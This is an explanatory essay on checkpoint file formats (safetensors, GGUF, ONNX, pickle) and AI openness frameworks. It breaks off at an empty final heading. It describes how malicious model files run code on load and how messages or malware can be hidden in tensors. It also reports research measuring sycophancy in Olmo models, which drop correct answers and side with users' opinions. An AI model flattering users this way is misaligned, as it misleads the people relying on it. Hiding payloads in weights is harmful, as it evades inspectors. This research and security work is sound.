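# Open file formats as a model for inspectable AI checkpoints, and what publishing metadata would require of developers

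## Open file formats and what a model checkpoint contains

A file format is a set of rules for encoding information as bytes and decoding it again. An *open format* has a full public specification that anyone may implement, whether in free software or in a product for sale. Anyone with the specification can separate a file into its parts and identify each one. CSV (for tables), XML (for structured documents) and SVG (for drawings) are open formats. Makers of closed formats keep the rules as trade secrets, so everyone else must buy the maker's program or work out the rules by trial and error.

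The same approach could apply to trained AI models. A model is stored as one or more very large files, and a regulator or customer might reasonably want to know what is in them. Many developers keep these files secret, but the comparison largely holds because a format can be open even when the files that use it are private. A hospital can store its patient records as CSV without showing them to anyone. The rules for reading CSV are still public, and the hospital could publish a list of its columns without releasing any patient's data. How far this kind of partial disclosure can go for AI models depends on what a format's specification can define.

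The EU's directive on re-using public-sector documents, in the chapter *General Provisions*, defines a format as open if it is platform-independent and free of restrictions that would hinder re-use. It separately defines machine-readable formats as those in which software can easily identify individual facts and their structure. A photograph of a printed table, saved in an open image format, meets the first definition but not the second. Even when a format is published, a patent could still restrict who may implement it. According to W3C's *Scalable Vector Graphics (SVG) 2* (2026), members of the group responsible for SVG at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, have committed to royalty-free licensing for the current draft.

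### Syntax, schema and meaning

A specification can define a file's *syntax*, which is where each part begins and ends. It can also define which parts are required and which are optional. A *schema* is a machine-readable list of these parts that a program can use to check the file. Finally, a specification can define each part's *meaning*, which is what the part stands for or what a program should do with it.

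Archivists, who have to keep files usable for future generations, make a similar division. Their main reference model is the Open Archival Information System. Dublin Core's *Open Archival Information System* lists the model's 2025 edition as an ISO standard. RODA Community's *Representation Information* explains that, in this model, structure information turns bits into characters, pixels or tables, while semantic information covers such things as the human language of a text and the meaning of its scientific terms. Each explanation may itself need explaining, and the chain stops at what the intended readers already know, so whether a file is understandable depends partly on who is reading it. The archivists' "structure" includes both syntax and schema, which are worth separating because a readable file can still lack a part that somebody needs.

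CSV, short for comma-separated values, is almost all syntax. Programs had exchanged CSV files for a long time before Shafranovich (2005), in *Common Format and MIME Type for Comma-Separated Values (CSV) Files*, a memo better known as RFC 4180, set down the rules that most of them seemed to follow. A small file under those rules could read:

```
sample,mass,measured
A7,12,03/04/2025
A8,"1,250",05/04/2025
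```

Each record takes one line, and commas separate its fields. The mass in the last row contains a comma, so double quotes surround it, and a program that follows this rule finds three fields in that row rather than four. A quotation mark inside a quoted field appears twice for a similar reason. With these rules and a few more, a program written by someone else can split the file into the right cells.

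The CSV file doesn't specify whether 12 is in grams or kilograms, or whether the first measurement took place in March or April. Even the top line may or may not be a header, because under RFC 4180 a header has the same form as any other record, and only an optional label outside the file indicates whether one is present. W3C (2016) called CSV "a poor format for data" because it has no way to state a column's type or whether its values must be unique. The syntax is also looser than the example suggests. Shafranovich wrote that no formal specification existed, and noted that some programs, including Microsoft Excel, did not use double quotes at all. Shafranovich (2024) drafted a revision under the same title, but the draft expired without becoming a standard.

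The usual remedy is a second file. In alphagov's *Common Format and MIME Type for Comma-Separated Values (CSV) Files*, the UK government endorses RFC 4180 for publishing tables and advises publishers to keep column types and similar information separate from the CSV file. W3C standardized such companion descriptions in December 2015 and intends programs to use them to validate, convert or display tables. People still have to decide which fields a description needs. In a message that Gregg Kellogg quoted on a W3C mailing list, a reader of the candidate text was surprised that the core properties of a column did not include a unit of measure. The companion file is nonetheless an important precedent, because people can read a description of a table without ever receiving the table.

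XML (Extensible Markup Language) puts names into the file itself. Instead of separating values with commas, an author wraps each value in a pair of tags, and the tags can nest. The running example in W3C's *XML Schema Part 0* (2004), a primer for people who write schemas, is a purchase order for household goods. One item in such an order might be:

```
<item partNum="318-KD">
  <productName>Desk lamp</productName>
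  <quantity>2</quantity>
  <USPrice>24.50</USPrice>
</item>
```

XML's basic rules concern only syntax. W3C's *Extensible Markup Language (XML) 1.0 (Fifth Edition)* (2008) calls a document *well-formed* if, among other things, every opening tag has a matching closing tag and the elements nest without overlapping. If the last tag above were misspelled, a conforming program would have to report a fatal error and stop normal processing. To be *valid*, a document must also follow the rules declared for its document type. W3C gives the example of `<greeting>Hello, world!</greeting>`, a complete document that is well-formed but not valid because it comes with no declared rules.

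The schema for the purchase order supplies rules of that kind, which a program can check without human judgment. The lamp's entry must have a part number consisting of three digits, a hyphen and two capital letters. A product name, a quantity and a price must follow in that order. The quantity must be a whole number from 1 to 99, and the price must be a decimal number. A shipping date after the price is optional. The test fails if the customer orders 100 lamps or the clerk forgets the part number.

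A file can pass validation against a schema and still contain errors. W3C's sample order is dated October 20, 1999, but includes a baby monitor with a shipping date of May 21, 1999, five months earlier. The order passes because both dates are valid and the schema has no rule connecting them. The schema also requires a list of items but sets the minimum number of items at zero, so an order for nothing would pass too. Whoever writes the schema decides how strict the test is. The sample schema accepts any text as the name of a US state, and the primer later shows a tighter version that accepts only the standard abbreviations.

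A part can also be valid without being legible. XML Schema has a type, base64Binary, for arbitrary bytes written as ordinary characters. W3C's example value is `GpM7`, which decodes to the three bytes 26, 147 and 59. A program can confirm that the encoding is correct, but the type doesn't show whether those bytes are a green pixel, part of an encrypted contract, or noise. W3C's XML specification explicitly leaves the meaning of elements to the applications that use them.

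SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is one such application. It is a language based on XML, and its specification attaches a definite effect to each part of a drawing. Here is a circle:

```
<circle cx="300" cy="225" r="100" fill="red"/>
```

W3C's chapter on geometry defines `cx` and `cy` as the horizontal and vertical coordinates of the center and `r` as the radius. On a canvas 6 centimeters wide and 5 high, divided into 600 by 500 units, the line produces a red disc with a radius of 1 centimeter, centered 3 centimeters from the left edge and 2.25 from the top. Two programmers working independently can write viewers that draw the same disc. The definitions also cover mistakes. A viewer must treat a negative radius as zero and draw nothing, but a negative `cx` is valid and just moves the circle.

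Of the three formats, SVG comes closest to the ideal of a file whose every part a reader can understand from public documents alone. But an SVG file may also contain scripts, which are programs. The circle above comes from an example in W3C's *Scripting and Interactivity*, in which a script runs whenever the user clicks on the circle. If the radius is 100, the script doubles it; otherwise the script halves it. Anyone who knows a little programming can tell from these few lines that the circle alternates between two sizes. If a script has several thousand lines, the reader may have to run it to find out what it draws, even though the rules of the scripting language are as public as the rules for circles.

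W3C manages the risk by limiting where scripts run. Its *Conformance Criteria* includes a "secure static" processing mode that permits neither scripts nor references to outside files. W3C's *SVG Integration* requires scripts to be disabled in a drawing that a web page shows through the ordinary HTML image element. The effect of the same file therefore depends on where someone opens it.

A public specification does not by itself make content understandable, for reasons that differ by format. A CSV file lacks the information a reader needs to understand its contents. In an XML file, the author may have encoded that information. In a scripted SVG drawing, all of it is visible, but as a program whose effects the reader has to work out. AI models mostly present this last problem.

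### Weights, tensors and checkpoints

A language model or an image generator turns numerical input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The *weights*, or *parameters*, are the numbers it multiplies by and adds. Developers set them through training, which starts from more or less random weights. A program runs the model on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The model's design and final weights determine its output for a given input, apart from any randomness the developer deliberately adds when the model picks its words. Two models with the same design but different weights can therefore behave quite differently.

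Developers store the weights as *tensors*. A tensor is an array of numbers with a stated shape and number type. A plain list is a tensor with one dimension and a table is a tensor with two. A toy layer with three inputs and two outputs might have a tensor of shape 2 × 3:

```
0.12  -0.80   0.05
0.40   0.33  -0.27
```

If the inputs are x₁, x₂ and x₃, the first output is 0.12x₁ − 0.80x₂ + 0.05x₃, and the second row gives the second output in the same way. Real layers take thousands of inputs, with simple non-linear steps between layers, and a large language model has billions of weights spread over hundreds of tensors or more. The number type determines how many bytes each weight takes up. At two bytes each, a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes.

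A *checkpoint* is the file, or set of files, that holds a model's weights at one moment. The word comes from the practice of saving a training run at intervals so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. To resume properly, the training program also needs the *optimizer state*, the working figures of the procedure that adjusts the weights. Adam, a widely used procedure, keeps two extra numbers for every weight: running averages of its recent error signals and of their squares. At four bytes per number, that comes to 56 gigabytes for the 7-billion-weight model, four times the size of the weights. Developers normally leave the optimizer state out of the copy used to answer users' questions. A single training run can also produce many checkpoints, so anyone writing a rule about "the model" has to specify which of these files it covers.

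The byte layouts of checkpoint formats vary, but common open ones have a *header*, which names each tensor and gives its type, shape and position without its values. Checkpoints therefore have a syntax and something like a schema, much as XML does. Unlike the radius of the SVG circle, however, the 0.12 in the toy layer has no documented meaning. It multiplies the first input, but no specification describes what it contributes to the model's answers, because nobody chose the number to stand for anything.

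A *hash* is a short value that can be computed from any file and changes if any byte of the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 hexadecimal characters for a file of any size. No one has published a practical method for recovering a file from its SHA-256 hash, or for constructing a second file with the same hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret checkpoint as a *commitment*, a value that lets anyone who later gains access to the file check that it has not changed. Until then, outsiders cannot learn anything about the file's contents from the hash.

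How a developer releases a model determines whether outsiders can open its checkpoint. An *open-weight model*, such as Meta's Llama models, is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the training data and code are not public. Other developers offer a model only as a service, as Anthropic does with its Claude models. The user sends a request to computers run by the developer or a partner and receives only the answer. The user cannot read the checkpoint's header or compute its hash, and cannot be sure that today's answers come from the same checkpoint as yesterday's.

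Anyone can download an open-weight model's file and look up its format, so releasing the weights already provides much of the disclosure. When the weights are secret, outsiders depend on a separate description of the file. Such a description is a *model record*, a structured, machine-readable account of a model that the developer can publish apart from the weights. A legislature could require developers to keep their checkpoints in a format with public syntax, which would probably be a small burden because they could still keep the weights secret. It could also prescribe a schema for the record. A program could then reject a record with missing fields, but it would accept a false entry in the right form, and readers would have no file to check the entry against. Neither rule would disclose what the weights mean, and even the people who hold them have no specification of that to publish.

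## How checkpoint formats describe their contents

Developers commonly share models in four publicly documented formats: the default format of PyTorch, a widely used library for building and training models; safetensors; GGUF; and ONNX. The formats differ in how much a reader can learn from a file without running it, and in which fields a file must contain before a program will accept it. A public format is of little use to inspectors if they must run a file to see what it contains, or if authors may leave the interesting fields empty.

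### Pickle and the risks of loading a model

PyTorch's default files use pickle, Python's built-in method of saving objects. A pickle is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Some instructions supply plain data, such as numbers or text. Others make Python look up a function by name and call it, because Python cannot rebuild every kind of object from data alone. Pickle sets no limit on which function the instructions may name, so whoever writes the file can pick one that deletes documents or sends passwords to another computer, and Python will call it while loading the file. Andersen, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training*, trace the risk to the format's flexibility, since pickle can save any Python object and has no schema to restrict it.

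For the same reason, pickle has no mandatory fields. A PyTorch file can contain a set of named tensors, a complete model or an unrelated list of text strings, and all three are valid. Python includes a tool that prints the instructions without running them, and the output often includes the tensors' names and shapes. But the reader still has to work out what the instructions would build, and a hostile author can make them hard to follow.

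PyTorch now loads checkpoints in a restricted mode unless the user turns it off. This mode accepts tensors and simple values and refuses to import anything else, so the user has to get the code that defines the model separately. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) points out that this moves part of the risk to that code, which can also come from an untrustworthy source.

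Their study is the most direct evidence on whether a better file format makes loading safe. They read the official documentation of five machine-learning frameworks and five model-sharing websites. They then searched for flaws in Keras and Skops (an add-on for the scikit-learn library), the two tools that both restored a complete model from one file and advertised a secure way to do it. Both tools describe the model in JSON, a plain-text format for named values, instead of pickle. By studying the source code, the researchers found three previously unknown flaws in each tool, and all six let a malicious file run any code the attacker chose when the file was loaded. In some cases the loader checked one part of the description and acted on another. In others it silently fell back on an older format that lacked the same protection. The maintainers have since fixed all six flaws.

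JSON cannot run anything by itself. The danger arose because Keras and Skops used the JSON text to decide which Python functions to call, so the description effectively became a program. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that the risk depends on how much a file can express, whatever its format. TensorFlow's SavedModel format supports this conclusion. It stores a model as a graph of operations, without pickle, but TensorFlow's developers still describe loading an untrusted model as insecure.

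Scanning files for malicious content is a weak substitute for limiting what they can do. The researchers uploaded their test files to the Hugging Face Hub, which hosts more than two million models, with the company's permission and several weeks after the flaws had become public. The site labeled two of the malicious Skops files "Safe" because none of its scanners supported that format. It also labeled harmless Keras models "Unsafe" if they contained a kind of layer that can hold custom code. Protect AI, one of the companies that scan the Hub, had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models by April 2025, but nobody knows how many of those were similar false alarms.

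People seem to trust the labels. The researchers showed short scripts to 53 people who had loaded or shared models before. With Keras's "safe mode" off, 44 worried that the file might run arbitrary code. With it on, only 8 did, although all three Keras flaws could be exploited with safe mode on. The sample is small, and they treat the result as only indicative.

Digregorio and colleagues left safetensors and GGUF for future work, so the case for the safety of those two formats rests on their design. A loader that can produce only tensors and text does not need to look up functions named in the file. The format itself gives an attacker no way in, though a programming error in the loader still could.

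### Safetensors, byte by byte

Hugging Face developed safetensors to replace pickle. According to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), safetensors is now the default format on the Hugging Face Hub, and its maintainers are working with the PyTorch team on using it within PyTorch.

Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors* defines the safetensors file format in about a page. The first eight bytes give the header's length in bytes, as a whole number with the least significant byte first. The header comes next, written in JSON, and the rest of the file is tensor data.

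mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* (2024) illustrates the header with a model that has a single layer, turning 784 inputs into 10 outputs. The layer has a 10 × 784 tensor of weights and a second tensor of 10 numbers, called biases, which it adds to the outputs. In the official notation, and with spaces and line breaks added for legibility, the header is:

```
{ "fc.weight": { "dtype": "F32",
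                 "shape": [10, 784],
                 "data_offsets": [0, 31360] },
  "fc.bias":   { "dtype": "F32",
                 "shape": [10],
                 "data_offsets": [31360, 31400] } }
```

`F32` means 32-bit floating-point numbers, which take up 4 bytes each, so the weights need 10 × 784 × 4 = 31,360 bytes and the biases need 10 × 4 = 40. The offsets give each tensor's starting position and the position just after its end, counted from the beginning of the data section. The shapes also give the parameter count, which is 10 × 784 + 10 = 7,850.

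Without the extra spaces, this header is 139 bytes long. The official library adds five spaces at the end to reach a multiple of eight, so N is 144. The data section starts at byte 152, and the whole file is 8 + 144 + 31,400 = 31,552 bytes. Offsets counted from the start of the file would have been more convenient for readers, as mmapped.blog argues, but they would depend on the length of the header, which depends on how many digits the offsets have.

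A program needs only the first 152 bytes to list every tensor in this file. The advantage grows with the size of the model, because the library rejects any header over 100 megabytes, while the data can run to hundreds of gigabytes. Andersen and colleagues contrast this with pickle, where a program has to read the entire file before using any tensor. The layout would also let a developer publish the header of a secret checkpoint without the weights, although the tensor shapes alone can reveal a good deal about the model's design.

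The official Safetensors library also checks the header against the rest of the file. The code in *tensor.rs* sorts the tensors by position, then checks that the first starts at 0, that each later one starts exactly where the previous one ends, and that the length of each matches its shape and number type. The end of the last tensor plus the length of the header plus 8 must also equal the size of the file. Here that is 31,400 + 144 + 8 = 31,552, so the file passes. If somebody appended a 100-byte message, the file would be 100 bytes too long and the library would reject it. Hugging Face adopted the rule against gaps between tensors to prevent polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once and may look harmless in one of them.

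The check guarantees that every byte of the data section belongs to a tensor in the header, but not that the tensor is what it appears to be. An author could add a third tensor named `fc.extra`, fill it with an encrypted message and adjust the header, and the file would pass. The weights themselves can also carry hidden content. Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier researchers who hid entire malware programs in a model's parameters without making the model perform worse. Such a program would not run when the file is loaded, but a complete list of the file's tensors would not reveal it.

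The header does not describe what the model is for, or even how to run it. The name `fc` is a common abbreviation for a "fully connected" layer, but the developer could have called the tensors `a` and `b`. A reader might recognize 784 as the number of pixels in a 28 × 28 image and guess that the ten outputs are the digits 0 to 9, but the same header would fit a model that assigns one of ten diagnoses from 784 blood measurements. The header also omits any instruction to multiply by one tensor and add the other, so to run the model a user needs its program code and usually a separate configuration file.

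There is one place in the header for other information. An author may add an entry called `__metadata__`, which holds pairs of text:

```
"__metadata__": { "license": "Apache-2.0",
                  "trained_on": "public web pages" }
```

The whole entry is optional, and the format defines none of the keys inside it. An author could write `terms` instead of `license`, or enter any text as the license, and the file would still be valid. A program therefore has no reliable place to look for the license. The format requires nothing about training data, lineage or permitted uses. It does not require a tensor either, so a sixteen-byte file whose header is a pair of empty braces followed by six spaces passes every check.

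Safetensors also leaves some freedom in the order of the tensors, which affects the file's hash. The official library sorts tensors of the same type by name, so it would place the biases first, at offsets 0 to 40, and the weights at 40 to 31,400. The file with the weights first is also valid and contains the same 7,850 numbers, but it has a different hash. Changing one word in `__metadata__` also changes the hash. A rule requiring developers to publish a model's hash would need to specify whether to hash the file or the numbers in it.

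### GGUF's named keys

GGUF is a format for running finished models, and people often use it to run open-weight models on their own computers. It belongs to ggml, a software library for that purpose. ggml's *gguf.md* sets out the specification. A file starts with the letters GGUF and a version number, which safetensors lacks. Then come a count of the tensors, a count of the metadata entries, the entries themselves, a list of the tensors and finally the data. Each metadata entry has a key, a type and a value. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, they could include:

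```
general.architecture    = "llama"
llama.context_length    = 8192
llama.embedding_length  = 4096
llama.block_count       = 32
```

These keys have public definitions. The context length, for instance, is the length in tokens (words and word fragments) of the input on which the developer trained the model. The block count is the number of repeated groups of layers that make up most of the model. The specification requires seven such keys for the `llama` architecture and five for the older GPT-2.

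ggml adopted named keys after trouble with its earlier formats, which stored the same settings as a plain list of numbers. Programs had to know in advance what each position in the list stood for, and the file did not identify the model's architecture. Anyone who added a setting made the file unreadable to existing programs, which had no dependable way to detect the change. The move from a bare list to named entries resembles the step from CSV to XML.

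GGUF also has standard keys for much of what safetensors leaves to free text. An author can give the license as a standard code, link to the training datasets, and name each parent model with its version, author and web address. But all of these keys are optional, and the specification advises programs to treat missing ones as unknown.

The required keys are the ones that software needs. If `llama.block_count` is missing, a program cannot set up the model, and the user notices at once. A wrong value is also likely to cause an error, because the number of blocks will not match the tensors in the file. But a model runs normally with no license entry or with a false list of datasets. Designers of a format for running models have little reason to require a field that the program never uses, and they cannot test whether an author filled it in honestly. A legislature that wanted the file to include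 information about lineage or training data would have to require it itself.

GGUF also lacks some necessary information. The value `llama` only names an architecture, which a program must implement itself. The ggml project has discussed storing the model's calculations in the file but has not settled on a format. GGUF files can also store the bytes of each number in either of two orders. The specification acknowledges that it provides no way to tell which order a file uses, and advises programs to assume the more common one.

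GGUF puts its metadata before the weights, as safetensors does, so the metadata is easy to read separately. GGUF Parser (2025) fetches only the pieces it needs from a remote file and can estimate how much memory a model will take without downloading the whole model.

### ONNX's computation graph

ONNX, short for Open Neural Network Exchange, is a format for moving models between frameworks. Unlike safetensors and GGUF, it stores the calculation along with the weights, in the form of a *computation graph*. Each node in the graph applies one operation to some inputs and passes on the result. In simplified notation, the single-layer model would be:

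```
input:   x, a table with 784 columns
node:    y = Gemm(x, fc.weight, fc.bias, transB=1)
output:  y, a table with 10 columns
```

The `Gemm` operator multiplies two tables of numbers and adds a third array to the result. The setting `transB=1` swaps the rows and columns of the second table before the multiplication so that the sizes fit. A reader can therefore tell whether the model multiplies by `fc.weight` or adds it.

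ONNX publishes a versioned definition of every standard operator. Once ONNX marks an operator as stable, later versions must not change what it does. The definitions fix the effect of each node, apart from small rounding differences between programs, much as W3C's definitions fix how a circle is drawn in SVG.

ONNX also requires more structure than safetensors. A model must state which version of the format it uses, and ONNX provides a checking program that enforces this. Field comments on docs.rs add that the model must import at least one set of operators and specify its version. The main graph must have a name, and its inputs and outputs must have names, types and a stated number of dimensions. The nodes must be ordered so that a program can work through them from first to last, without loops back to earlier ones. The specification defines only two standard properties for recording where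 a model came from, the author and the license, and both are optional. It has no standard property for training data or parent models, so anyone who wants to record them has to invent a key.

The graph is fully explicit as long as the model uses only standard operators. ONNX also lets developers add their own operators, and a program that does not support them must reject the model. A reader of such a file would see the custom operator's name and inputs but would need the developer's documentation or code to learn what it does. The restriction to known operators is also the main reason to consider ONNX safer than pickle. Digregorio and colleagues report that scikit-learn's documentation calls ONNX the most secure way to save a model, although ONNX cannot represent many scikit-learn models and is less suited to further training.

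Like a safetensors header, an ONNX graph can exist apart from the weights. ONNX files use the Protocol Buffers encoding, which limits them to two gigabytes, so developers of larger models have to store the tensor data in a second file. The main file must name the second file and can include a hash of it. A developer could therefore share the graph alone, with every operation and tensor shape in it. That would reveal far more detail than a header, and a company with a secret design would have more reason to resist it.

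As with the long SVG script, a reader who has the complete graph and weights still can't tell from them which parts produce which behavior. The graph of a large language model may have thousands of nodes, but none is specifically for refusing dangerous requests or translating French.

### ModelPack's package around the model

A released model usually consists of several files, which may include a vocabulary, a configuration file, a license and a README as well as the checkpoint. Large checkpoints are split into pieces, and each safetensors header covers only its own piece, so the library's check on the remaining pieces would not detect that one is missing. ModelPack is a standard for bundling all these files. It is a project of the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source software for running programs in data centers. CNCF's *ModelPack* lists the project as accepted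 in May 2025 at the "Sandbox" level, which is for early-stage projects.

ModelPack reuses the packaging that companies already use for server software. A build tool turns each of the model's files into a *layer* and lists the layers in a manifest, as slides by ModelPack show. Companies can then store and distribute the model with the systems they use for other software. CNCF presents ModelPack as a way to keep models from being tied to one tool's packaging. Docker, whose software made this kind of package popular, now lets users save models in ModelPack format.

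ModelPack standardizes how a model is packaged but not the model itself, which limits how much it can help an inspector. For compatibility, the specification contains only part of a model's metadata and "handles model artifacts as opaque binaries" (CNCF, 2025). Software that follows it can use a layer's hash to confirm that the file arrived unchanged, but does not need to know what the file contains. It would treat a safetensors file with an informative header the same way as a block of random bytes.

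Docker's *modelpack* (2026), the code Docker uses to read and write model packages, includes fields for the model's authors, license, architecture and number of parameters, links to its training datasets, and the date its training data ends. It has a field for the model's family, such as `llama3`, but none for the specific model it was made from. The description is stored in a small separate file, so people could read it without access to the weights.

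Nearly all of these fields are optional too, and they may not survive a change of format. When Docker's code converts a ModelPack description into Docker's own format, it drops the extended metadata. If an author fills in nothing at all, the code still writes a description:

```
{ "descriptor": {},
  "modelfs": { "type": "layers",
               "diffIds": [ ...one hash per layer... ] },
  "config": {} }
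```

The hashes identify the exact files in the package, and a signature could tie them to a particular publisher. The braces that would have held the license, datasets and architecture are empty.

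## The case for publishing the weights, code and data

If a developer kept a model secret but filled in every optional field in GGUF and Docker's packages, readers would learn what the developer wrote about the model but could not compare it with the model itself. Some researchers and open-source advocates conclude that a public specification helps only people who also have the file.

The file formats support this argument. The safetensors library catches errors by comparing the header with the data that follow it, and a false block count in a GGUF file is detectable because it does not match the tensors. Neither check works on a header alone. Anyone could type the header of the single-layer model with 7,850 parameters into a text editor without training anything. On this view, a record of a secret model has the same weakness, because it describes a file that nobody else can open.

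Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, compute the hash and run the model on the tests whose results the developer reported. But the weights reveal little about the training data. Checking a metadata entry about that data also requires the data itself and the code that turned it into weights. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) object in *The Model Openness Framework* that most developers of public models release only the architecture and final weights, so users must rely on "limited claims reported by the model producers". They want developers to publish everything they produced while developing the model.

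### The Model Openness Framework

The Model Openness Framework ranks releases by how complete they are. *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (LF AI & Data, 2024) turns it into requirements, with 17 components and three classes. Class III is the lowest, and each higher class includes everything in the classes below it.

| Class | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights, a technical report or research paper, evaluation results, and short documents describing the model (a *model card*) and its data (a *data card*) |
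| II, Open Tooling | Also the code for training, testing and running the model, the evaluation data, and supporting software |
| I, Open Science | Also a research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them, and intermediate checkpoints with training logs |

Nearly every component needs a license that lets anyone use, study, change and share it for any purpose, so a model whose license forbids certain uses gets no class. Datasets are the exception, and Class I allows them under any license or none because developers seldom own the copyright in the text they train on. A developer may also link to the raw data instead of hosting it, as long as the code that processed it is public. Even so, White and colleagues describe data as the part developers most often hold back, and *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026) still lists missing datasets among the main problems.

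Every class requires the final weights and, where there is one, the final optimizer state. The wording on the optimizer state is inconsistent, since one sentence recommends it and the next requires it. Intermediate checkpoints are optional except in Class I, which requires them from "key" stages of training, with their optimizer states, but sets no minimum number.

With intermediate checkpoints, their optimizer states and the training data in order, an outsider could test the developer's account of one stretch of training, which the final weights alone don't allow. They could resume training from one checkpoint on the data that came next, continue for a few thousand steps, and see whether the result comes close to the next published checkpoint. This would cost a small fraction of what repeating the whole run would. The result would probably not match exactly, because training rarely produces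 the same numbers twice.

The framework has looser requirements for file formats. The weights must be in a format compatible with popular software, and the specification lists TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch and ONNX as examples. Even a pickle file would qualify, despite its risks. Metadata about lineage is optional, and the specification defines no profile for it. A machine-readable configuration file lists the published components and their licenses. It also has fields for the original model and any later training, so the framework includes a small model record, but in a separate file from the weights.

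A later version of *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) treats publishing the weights alone as insufficient, conceding that a Class III release is not transparent enough to confirm all of the producer's claims. A Class II release lets outsiders rerun the developer's tests, but only a Class I release lets them compare the data card with the data.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the most widely used definition of open-source software, has weaker data requirements. Its Open Source AI Definition sets a single standard instead of classes. A developer must release the parameters and the complete code for training and running the system, but only enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. This information includes a full description of how the developer obtained, selected, labeled and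 filtered the data, and lists of the datasets that others can download or buy. The definition lists intermediate checkpoints and the final optimizer state only as examples of what a release might include, and it has no rule on file formats.

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* asks developers only for descriptions and lists of their data, but OSI's answers to common questions in it tell them to share any data they can legally pass on. Both accept a description in place of data that the developer cannot share, such as medical records. In OSI's example, a hospital uses the description to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' data.

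OSI defends this exception on legal grounds. The law may allow a developer to train on a text but not to redistribute it, and a work in the public domain in one country may be under copyright in another. OSI argues that requiring every dataset to be public would shrink open-source AI to a tiny niche. Its *Explaining the concept of Data information* adds that such a rule would put open projects at a disadvantage against secretive companies. Critics on OSI's own forum disagree in a thread titled *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*.

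The disagreement is partly about purpose. OSI wants people to be able to modify a system, and they can do that without the original data by training the published weights further. But the critics have the better argument when the purpose is to check whether a developer's account is true. Outsiders can't check a description of a secret dataset against the data, just as they can't check a record of a secret checkpoint against the weights. Advocates of full release reject the record as a substitute for the weights, but OSI accepts the description as a substitute for the data.

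OSI's volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Five passed, including OLMo and Pythia, two families with public intermediate checkpoints. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components, license terms or both. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that the definition did not gain support, and notes that people now talk more about "open-weight" models.

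### What outsiders have learned from Olmo

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute, publishes far more than the weights of its Olmo models (formerly spelled OLMo). In its November 2025 announcement, *Olmo 3*, Ai2 argues that a finished model is only a snapshot of a long process, and that the whole process should be open. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The release includes all the intermediate checkpoints, the training data for each stage, the code and the logs. For the first stage alone, Ai2 published the pool of 9 trillion tokens from which it drew the training text.

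The newest family, announced in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, dated November 30, 2026, is smaller. It includes five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most saved every 1,000 steps. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight processors, so a university laboratory could repeat that whole run.

Outsiders have used Olmo 3 to study *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Researchers often blame preference training, in which a developer trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this explanation on Olmo 3 and two other model families. They measured sycophancy in the base model, which had learned only to continue text, and after each later stage.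 These are their results for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, in percent:

| Sycophantic behavior | Base model | After training on sample answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when the user objects | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinions | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |

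Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training began. Across the three families, preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Three of those four increases were in Olmo 3, so a study of Olmo alone would have given weaker evidence that preference training was not the main source. The largest late increase in the table, from 81.8 to 93.5, came during a further stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check. A researcher with only the final released weights could have measured the final scores but could not have told when the behavior arose.

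Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined the timing more closely, using 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models. In one test, a user describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The researchers insert a verdict of "wrong" as the model's first answer. The user then either claims to be fairly confident that the action was acceptable or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Across many such cases, an opposing opinion made Olmo 3 7B on average 24 percentage points more likely to reverse its verdict than a neutral remark did at the end of the first training stage. The difference was 59 points only 2,000 steps into the next stage.

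Ai2's published data show that the developers added examples of instructions and answers at that point, which likely explains the jump. The timing does not prove the cause, because the new data also contained more mathematics and code. But an outsider could test the explanation by training again from the checkpoint just before the jump, without the instruction examples. If the model were secret, only the company that built it could run this experiment.

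Huang and Cai also found that models trained from the same base give way on different questions. An earlier checkpoint from Tülu 3 70B's later training identified with 90% precision the questions on which the final model gave way most, compared with 50% for a sibling model from the same base. A record that names only the parent model would therefore be a poor guide to this behavior.

Other researchers have chosen OLMo for similar reasons. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compares ten OLMo 2 checkpoints, from early to late in the main training stage, with recordings of human brain activity. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) uses the separately published training stages to study where models' statements about themselves come from.

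A model's training data does not always explain its performance. *Watch the Weights* (2025) sampled an OLMo model's fine-tuning data, the examples used to train it further after the first stage, and found that about 5% to 8% concerned mathematics. The model still solved 8.5% of the problems in a test of school mathematics, compared with 80.6% for a version of Llama 3.

Undisclosed training data for one earlier model can also prevent outsiders from fully tracing how a later model was made. DR Tulu, a search agent, has a public training process but starts from an open-weight model whose original data are not fully available, so *Project Greenhouse* (2026) does not count it as fully open.

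### Objections to release

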